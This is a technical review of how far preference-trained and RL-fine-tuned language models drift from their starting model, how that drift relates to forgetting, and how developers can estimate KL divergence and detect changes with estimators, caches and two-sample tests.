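There is good evidence from preference training that a weak anchor allows more drift. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a relative of DPO with a hinge loss, and tried seven values of β. The KL at the end of training clearly depended on β for all three losses. At the same β, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally led to less drift than DPO or SLiC.

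RL can keep a model close to its starting point even with no reference policy in the objective. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept their older abilities much better than the supervised models did.

To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the learner's own correct answers both stayed fairly close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which learned from fixed answers, moved further and forgot more. The difference came from whether the learner generated the training responses. Learning from wrong answers doesn't explain why GRPO stayed close, because SimPO also learned from wrong answers and moved further.

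Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 3% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the 10:1 ratio, the model ends up giving the two correct answers 91% and 9% of the time, at a reverse KL of 1.1 nats from the starting model. Supervised training on only the rarer answer also produces a model that is always right, but its reverse KL is 3.5 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, RL converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model.

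Only the SimPO result here concerns reference-free preference training. It is a harsh test because the rejected answers came from an external model and the loss, as printed in the paper, lacks SimPO's length normalization. SimPO may drift less when trained on pairs sampled from the starting model.

### Over-optimization curves

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how summary quality changed with distance, using GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew, for all three losses. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

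They fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF. If d is the square root of the reverse KL, quality follows

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at a d that is e times larger. Since the KL is d², quality would be back where it started at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. A quadratic in d fits about as well, however, and puts the return at 4 times. The data therefore establish that quality declines beyond a certain distance, but not how quickly.

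The usual training statistics don't show where the win rate peaks. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. The log-probability of held-out preferred responses fell (likelihood displacement) both while the win rate was improving and after it began to decline.

These results are from 2024 and from small models, but they remain the most direct evidence on preference pairs. They support the view that too much drift is harmful. However, the win rate measures the skill that the training was meant to improve, so the curves don't show whether the models forgot anything else. Distance also grew with longer training and a weaker penalty, so it is hard to tell whether distance itself caused the harm. The peak can also move, as it did when Gorbatovski and colleagues refreshed the reference.

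### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The strongest evidence linking drift to the loss of earlier abilities is Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL on the new task predicts forgetting. In their toy classifier, supervised and RL runs fell on a single curve relating KL to forgetting. The relationship was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71), partly because both the KL and the accuracy were noisy estimates.

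To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the training data. They calculated which perfectly accurate labelling of the digits was closest to the original model and used it for supervised training. The resulting classifier forgot less than the one trained with RL. Supervised training on labels from an RL-trained classifier matched RL. The outputs the classifier learned seem to have mattered more than the training algorithm, though nobody has yet explained why a larger shift on one task should damage performance on others.

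Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues found the same pattern in safety behaviour (*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026). They used RL to make Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters safer, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K at several learning rates, with and without LoRA. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL from the model before fine-tuning grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats for a 200-token response.

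That figure is not a general limit. Larger models lost less at the same KL, and Song and colleagues' smaller DPO model still won 42% of its comparisons at more than twice that distance per token. How much a model loses at a given distance also depends on the starting model. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed a form of RL that gives extra weight to a model's worst responses, to keep its reward high even if later training moves it some distance. After further fine-tuning on code, models that had learned mathematics this way were 22% more accurate on a mathematics benchmark than models trained with GRPO.

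Drift from the starting model can also be an improvement. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning moved the alignment metrics by an average of 5 points, with 28 of the 60 results improving and 30 getting worse. In a further test on two of the models, a KL penalty at its strongest setting cut the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty pulled the models back towards their starting behaviour whether or not the change had been an improvement.

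A model's average score can hide serious losses in particular skills. Kumar and colleagues used RL to train vision-language models on single subjects such as medical images. One model's score for counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5 to 26.9, but its average over ten benchmarks barely changed because it had improved elsewhere. Its explanations stayed fluent even when they were wrong. When asked to count waterlilies, it listed the three real ones and then a fourth in a corner where there was none.

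At least for vision-language models, this contradicts the impression from *RL's Razor* that RL causes little forgetting. The same researchers found much less forgetting in text-only models. A model trained using GRPO with a KL penalty on the training prompts still lost 36% of its score on one benchmark. This shows a weakness in using the penalty as an anchor, since a penalty on medical questions doesn't directly restrain how the model counts flowers.

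### Forgetting what the learner has just learned

A penalty towards the starting model also can't protect skills the starting model never had. Shen and colleagues studied how models lose such skills during a single RL run, even though the problems stay the same. For each problem, they recorded the best success rate the model had reached so far. The gain is the average rise from the starting rate to that best rate, and the unrecovered loss is the average fall from the best rate to the current one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, in percentage points.

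| | Before RL | Standard RL | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Gain | – | 28.2 | 22.1 |
| Unrecovered loss | – | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |

Standard RL lost more than half of what it had gained. Replay counters this by storing the learner's correct answers and continuing to train on them with an ordinary likelihood objective. It reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight model-task combinations. In the eighth, standard RL had stopped learning early, so it had few gains to lose.

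Shen and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards the starting model at two strengths. On mathematics, both strengths reduced the gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On coding, the starting models could already solve about 80% to 86% of problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of this ability, but the models improved much less. At high learning rates, standard RL collapsed and the penalty didn't reliably prevent this, while training with replay remained stable.

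These results undermine the argument that because drift causes forgetting, staying close to the starting model must be the remedy. If the model learns to solve a problem halfway through training and then forgets how, returning to the starting model doesn't restore the solution. The results don't show that drift is harmless, however.

It's unclear how far this applies to preference pairs. In RL, the training responses change as the model changes, and this seems to cause much of the forgetting. When Shen and colleagues used supervised training on the successful responses from RL runs, models forgot more with the responses in their original order than with them shuffled. DPO on a fixed, shuffled dataset lacks that ordering, so it should cause less of this kind of forgetting. DPO that collects new pairs in every round could still cause it. Replay also resembles the likelihood terms in CPO and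 ORPO, which kept mathematics scores higher than DPO or SimPO did.

### Correctness-conditioned KL

Another objection to a KL penalty is that it covers the whole distribution of responses, including the bad ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise for tasks where a program can check the answers. Let q be the reference's probability of answering correctly and z the learner's. The forward KL then splits into three parts:

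KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = KL(q ‖ z) + q · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π_θ⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π_θ⁻).

Here π⁺ is a policy's distribution over its correct answers, π⁻ is its distribution over wrong answers, and KL(q ‖ z) compares only the two success rates. The KL(q ‖ z) term penalizes the learner for becoming more accurate, and the π⁻ term penalizes it for changing the distribution of its wrong answers. Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL) keeps only the comparison between the distributions over correct answers. In the harmless example above, where accuracy rose from 1% to 99%, the full KL was 4.5 nats and CoKL would be zero.

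*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also contains a proof that a full KL penalty keeps the best achievable accuracy below 100%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the reverse KL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), the same rule as before. With the forward KL, the best accuracy is

z = ½ · ( 1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq) ).

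| Starting accuracy | β | Best accuracy, reverse KL | Best accuracy, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The ceiling is severe at β = 1, but with the reverse KL it almost disappears at β = 0.1. The ceiling can't explain why penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 held back learning in Shen and colleagues' runs, where the penalty probably slowed the learner long before it came near any ceiling.

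To test retention in a different setting, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with RL, first on mathematics and then on chat. During the chat stage, they applied each penalty only to stored mathematics problems. In the mathematics scores below, 0 is the result of chat training without a penalty and 100 is the level before chat training. In the chat scores, 0 is the level before chat training and 100 is the result without a penalty.

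| Penalty | Mathematics (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B) | Chat (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse KL | 68, 26, −340 | 85, 102, 78 |
| Full forward KL | 71, 73, 45 | 93, 98, 102 |
| CoKL | 72, 75, 46 | 101, 101, 104 |

CoKL did slightly better than the full forward KL in every column, by up to 2 points on mathematics and 8 on chat. This fits the claim that a full penalty hinders learning, but the effect is modest. The choice between forward and reverse KL made a much larger difference in the two bigger models. The score of −340 means the 4-billion-parameter model forgot more with the penalty than without it. The scale exaggerates such results when the unpenalized model forgot little. The researchers had also tuned β only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

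CoKL needs a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Preference pairs indicate only which of two responses is better, so the method doesn't apply directly to DPO.

However, a forward KL penalty, unlike a reverse one, works without keeping the reference in memory, because its gradient requires samples from the reference but not their probabilities. Before the chat stage, the reference generated eight answers to each stored problem. Training then used only the text of the correct ones, along with fresh answers from the learner.

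### Content-free anchors

Kumar and colleagues' method, content-free anchoring (CFA), also replaces the reference with a cache. Developers can't know in advance which abilities training will damage, and no collection of examples covers them all, so CFA generates 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, with each token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. It runs the reference once on every sequence to predict the next token at each position, then removes the reference from GPU memory.

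Storing the full prediction for every position would take about 790 gigabytes with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. CFA stores a summary. Every token v has an embedding e_v, the vector that represents it inside the model, and the cache holds the average embedding under the reference's prediction. At each training step, the learner reads a few of the same sequences, and the loss adds a penalty proportional to

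‖ Σ_v π_θ(v | context) · e_v − Σ_v π_ref(v | context) · e_v ‖².

The penalty has more weight at positions where the reference policy spread its probability over a few plausible tokens. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the cache takes 10.7 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

A DPO cache can't limit drift in this way, because it covers only the logged responses. CFA's cache summarizes the reference's prediction over all tokens at 2.6 million positions, so a shift towards almost any other token changes the penalty. Whether a cache can limit drift therefore depends on what it stores and on whether the loss compares the learner with the cached values outside the training responses.

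Across nine RL runs, covering three subjects and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, CFA's largest loss on any of the ten benchmarks ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% per run. Each of the other methods lost at least 36% on some benchmark in at least one run. CFA added 11% to the time per step, compared with 37% for a KL penalty with the reference model kept loaded.

The random text did surprisingly well against real examples. A curated set of images and questions worked better with 320 sequences, but random text caught up at 640. On six further benchmarks, the curated set protected the model's ability to read text in images, which it had examples of, but not its ability to understand diagrams, which were missing from the set. Kumar and colleagues explain this by the shared weights. An anchor protects an ability if the model's predictions on the anchor are sensitive to the same weight changes as the ability,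 whatever the anchor is about.

The penalty compares average embeddings, so it can be zero even when the learner and the reference make different predictions. If three tokens had embeddings of −1, 0 and 1, a learner that split its probability evenly between the outer two would have the same average as a reference that always chose the middle one. Random-text anchors also can't prevent damage to an ability when the new task requires changing the same behaviour. Because the anchors contain no images, they don't restrain the part of the model that processes pictures.

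Since the penalty depends only on the learner's predictions for the anchors, a developer could add it to DPO or SimPO without changing the rest of the objective. Kumar and colleagues added it to supervised fine-tuning, where it cut the worst loss from 79% to 9%, but they didn't test it on preference pairs. It could also work against preference training, because it preserves the starting model's unwanted behaviors along with its skills.

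## Detecting drift

The most common mistake in measuring drift is computing it on the logged responses, which the training software scores anyway, instead of on responses sampled from the learner. Meng and colleagues reported a small KL for SimPO, but they measured it on held-out preferred responses, so it shows only how the learner scores text it didn't generate.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the learner that moved 5.91 nats has a log-ratio of −1.9 on the preferred response, A. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this mistake is easy to notice. It is harder to notice with other formulas. A popular estimator called k3, defined below, gives 3.8 on A and averages 16.3 over responses from the reference. Both values look plausible, but the reverse KL is 5.91 and the forward KL is 2.60. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3 for each token,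 warns that on text not sampled from the learner, the result stays nonnegative but estimates neither divergence.

Statistics on logged pairs can improve while the model breaks down. In one experiment in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, lowering β from 0.02 to 0.005 made a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model degenerate, yet the share of held-out pairs it ranked correctly rose from 53.6% to 68.0%.

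### Sampling from the learner

A developer can estimate the reverse KL by reloading the original model, with its tokenizer and chat template, and having the learner answer prompts that were not in the training data. Both models then compute the log-probability of every token in each answer, including the end-of-text token. The estimate is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the answers.

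The learner should sample at temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, because other settings change the distribution it samples from. Both models should run in the same software so that rounding differences aren't mistaken for drift. Running the whole procedure on the starting model first should give a value near zero.

Reweighting the logged responses can't replace sampling fresh ones, because the effective sample size would be tiny. When Song and colleagues tracked the reverse KL on 300 validation prompts over five passes through the data, DPO moved further from the reference than online-KL DPO did.

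To look for behaviour that the learner has lost, the developer samples answers to the prompts from the original model. The average of log π_ref(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x) over these answers estimates the forward KL.

### k1, k2 and k3

For a response that the learner generated, write r = π_ref(y|x) / π_θ(y|x). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators of the reverse KL:

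k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the plain log-ratio. It has the right average, but when the two models are close, positive and negative values nearly cancel and the average is noisy. k2 is never negative, but its average is wrong. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), that average is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL.

k3 is k1 plus r − 1. Over the learner's responses, r averages Σ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ) = 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 has the right mean. It is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1.

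Schulman tried all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives the bias and the standard deviation of a single sample, both as multiples of the true KL.

| | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

By these figures, k3 is the best choice, and Shah and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer it to k1 because it has lower variance. But preference training can move a model much further than 0.5 nats. Song and colleagues measured 44.9 nats after DPO, and at that distance k2 computed on whole responses would average at least 1,000.

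k3 can also fail at larger distances. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews. They then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and compared estimators. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

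The spread comes from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the learner almost never writes. When the learner does write one, r is very large. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability, but a sample with too few of these reviews would also lower the mean. Since k3 is k1 plus r − 1, a gap of −0.48 between their means implies that r averaged 0.52 instead of 1. The average of r is therefore a useful check, because a value well below 1 can mean that the learner has nearly stopped giving responses that were common before training.

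Summing per-token k3 values avoids most of this problem. The sum still has the right mean, and r is much less extreme for one token than for a whole response.

### Estimators with lower variance

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator based on Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique. At each position in a sampled response, the estimator replaces the log-ratio of the chosen token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions.

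Suppose that at some position the learner picks an odd token one time in 1,000, and the reference picks it one time in a million. k1 is about −0.001 in 999 samples out of 1,000 and 6.9 in the other, while the exact calculation gives 0.0059 every time. Amini and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and never has a higher variance than k1. On the film reviews, its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needs about half as many responses as k1 for the same precision.

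Computing the KL divergence exactly takes a lot of memory because it uses both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce the memory needed by computing the KL exactly on the k most likely tokens and sampling one token from the rest. They weight the sampled token so that the estimate is unbiased for any k.

An estimator that measures the KL well may be a poor training penalty. Zhang and Ba show that, in a token-level loss, k3 has the gradient of the forward KL on average, while k2 has the gradient of the reverse KL even though it is a biased estimate of the KL's value. A developer may therefore train with one estimator and should log another. For logging, k1 is simple and usually adequate once the KL is several nats, but the exact per-token KL is better when the KL is small.

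### What a developer can measure without the reference

All of these estimators need the original model to score new text. The table shows what a developer can do in each case.

| Original model | What a developer can measure | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| In memory | Reverse and forward KL at any point in training | Rare behaviour, and prompts outside the test set |
| On disk | The same, for each saved checkpoint | The same, plus changes that come and go between checkpoints |
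| Only cached | Log-ratios on the logged responses, and signals from the learner alone | All responses outside the cache |
| Lost | Signals from the learner alone, compared with any earlier records | Anything nobody recorded before training |

A developer who plans to delete the original model can first save records more useful than a DPO cache, such as the model's own answers to held-out prompts, with their log-probabilities. The developer can score these answers under the learner at any later time, and the average drop in log-probability estimates the forward KL. A normal DPO cache gives this estimate only if the original model generated the logged responses.

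Another useful record is the original model's full distribution over the first token of its answer. Both models predict that token from the prompt alone, so the stored distribution gives the exact reverse KL for it. The KL for the whole response is at least as large, because later tokens can't reduce it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per value, the distributions for 1,000 prompts take 256 megabytes. The first token is often informative about refusals, which tend to open differently from compliant answers, but it won't reveal a change that starts in the answer's second paragraph.

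*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies a similar idea to commercial models, whose customers see only the top few probabilities. Because identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities, the method requests a single token many times and tests whether the values have changed.

### Signals from the learner alone

The signals below need no reference probabilities, but a developer can only interpret them by comparison with the starting model's values, recorded before training.

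| Signal | What it can reveal | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Rambling, repetition or cut-off answers | Changed content at the same length |
| End-of-text probability | A tendency to stop too early or too late | Everything else about the answer |
| Entropy | Collapse onto a few answers | One narrow habit replacing another |
| Log-probability of preferred responses | Displacement of the logged responses | Where the lost probability went |
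| Capability and refusal tests | Damage to the tested behaviour | Behaviour with no test |
| Two-sample test on stored outputs | A broad change in the text | Rare behaviour, and whether the change is good |

Length is the easiest of these to measure and reveals the best-known failure of reference-free training, but the developer should measure it on generated text. Log-probabilities on held-out responses may not predict how long the model's answers will be. Meng and colleagues found that average log-probability on held-out responses rose with length more strongly after DPO than after SimPO (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.34), yet the DPO model's answers were about as long as the SimPO model's, or slightly shorter.

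The end-of-text probability can give an earlier warning. The developer feeds the learner complete responses and records the probability it assigns to stopping at the end of each response and at other points, such as paragraph breaks. This check requires no generation, so it can miss a learner that never reaches a natural stopping point in its own text.

Entropy is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the learner's own samples. In the A, B, C example, it falls from 0.68 nats for the reference to 0.33 for the learner that stayed close and 0.36 for the one that moved 5.91 nats away. Entropy normally drops after preference training, and here the size of the drop is almost no help in judging how far the learner moved from the reference.

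The log-probability of the preferred response does separate those two learners, rising for the near one and falling for the far one. In real training, displacement is often harmless, so a fall is a reason to read fresh samples but not enough to stop the run.

Capability and refusal tests are the most direct measure of what developers care about, but they have sampling error. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 2-point drop between two models could easily be due to chance. The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions and the analysis counts those on which only one succeeds.

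### Two-sample tests

A developer who saved some of the original model's outputs, but no probabilities, can still test whether the learner's outputs follow the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The test can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes this as a two-stage process of collecting data from the initial model and then looking for a change. In preference training, the developer has to collect that data before the original model becomes unavailable.

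Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Let S be the average similarity. The distance between the old and new samples is then

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new).

If both samples come from the same distribution, D is close to zero. To see how large D could be by chance, the software shuffles the responses between the two samples many times and recomputes D each time. It reports a change if the original D is larger than nearly all of the shuffled values.

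With 25 prompts, ten 50-token responses to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization (reduced numerical precision) and a watermark. Gao and colleagues also tested fine-tuning by training Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, within the range that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO. After 42 updates, the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so on Wikipedia prompts even when the training data was computer code, so the effects of training had spread well beyond the topic.

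Even a small amount of training is detectable, so a positive result is expected after a full preference run. The size of D is more informative. Gao and colleagues found that one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A developer can similarly compare D with the distances between known models.

A negative result is only weak evidence that two models are the same. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results for the same kind of test. Its power against quantized versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually near 5%, the rate expected by chance. Differences in inference software also caused false results, so both sets of outputs should come from the same software.

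Another weakness of the similarity measure is that D depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If the old model answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and the new one answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often, D is zero even though the models never give the same answer. But one extra word at the start of every response shifts all the later tokens and can make a trivial change look large.

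A stronger comparison is possible if the original weights still exist but the learner is available only as a service that returns text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that draws one response from the service and typically 100 from the original model. The test ranks the responses by their probability under the original model and checks whether the service's response ranks as one from the original model would.

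### How many samples rare changes need

The average KL is fairly easy to measure, but rare changes are much harder to find. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, estimates of the average KL from one response to each of 512 prompts had a standard deviation of about 2% of the true value.

Suppose the learner's KL rises by 50 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and doesn't change on the others. This adds 0.05 nats to the average, less than a third of the 0.16-nat standard deviation in that experiment. If the developer tests 1,000 random prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is affected. If one is, it stands out in a list of results for each prompt but is hard to detect in the mean.

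Counting a behaviour has a similar limit. If it occurs with frequency p, the chance of never seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100 behaviour at least once therefore takes about 300 samples, and a one-in-10,000 behaviour takes about 30,000. Conversely, if n samples contain no instance, the developer can be 95% confident that the frequency is below 3/n. The two-sample test above used 250 responses from each model, so a behaviour rarer than about 1.2% would have more than a 5% chance of not appearing in a model's sample.

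The choice of prompts matters more than the number of samples. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a dangerous request, and the learner complies with such requests one time in 100. The developer needs about 300,000 samples from random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but only about 300 if every prompt is a dangerous request.

If compliance nearly always starts with one of a few words, the developer can read the model's probability of those words directly, even when it is as low as one in 10,000. This works only for behaviour that someone has thought of and can recognize from its first words.

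### Tails, groups and the original model

Because a mean hides rare changes, a drift report should also include high percentiles of the log-ratio, such as the 95th and 99th, and separate results for groups of prompts such as medical questions, code and dangerous requests. Reading the learner's responses with the highest log-ratios also helps, because their probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the original model.

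Drift is uneven within responses too. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that after DPO on Mistral 7B, a small share of tokens had very different probabilities than under the reference policy, and that this share grew as β shrank. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect those whose probabilities had barely changed.

Bhandari and colleagues give a clear example of a misleading mean. They trained a model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, which was a very strong signal. During the second stage, the average reward margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23 because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. But the share of pairs with a higher margin than the original model's fell from 67.3% to 57.4%.

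When the model learned honesty and then instruction-following, its margins on honesty pairs rose by an average of 0.33 per token. About three quarters of that gain came from the quarter of pairs on which it was most confident after the first stage. These scores come from logged pairs, so they share the weakness described at the start of this section, but log-ratios on fresh samples can be broken down by confidence in the same way.

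If the reference changes during training, the developer should report the learner's distance from the original model as well as from the latest reference. In Zhang and Ba's method, the reference is a moving average of the learner's past weights. According to their analysis, if the gradient stays roughly constant, the gap between the learner and the reference settles at a fixed size, however far both have moved from the original model.

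### Testing whether drift is harmful

None of these distances shows whether a change improved the model. Gao and colleagues compared D with the difference in accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for many pairs of model versions. D explained only 39% of the variation in that difference. Several pairs were far apart but about equally accurate because both versions failed nearly every problem. For example, one version wrote incorrect code while the other produced nonsense.

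Measured drift therefore needs a second test, for answer quality. Judges who don't know which model wrote which answer can compare the learner's responses with the original model's, or with stored ones if the original is gone, starting with the prompts that have the largest log-ratios. The test should also include random prompts, because the most changed responses aren't typical and can't show how much the model has gained or lost overall.

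One such test may not be enough. In Song and colleagues' chat experiment, DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 28.4%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 on a scale of 1 to 10. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates training methods poorly, so the drop is weak evidence of harm. A larger test of multi-turn conversation would be more informative, because most of the drop came in the second turn, where the score fell from 7.89 to 7.41.
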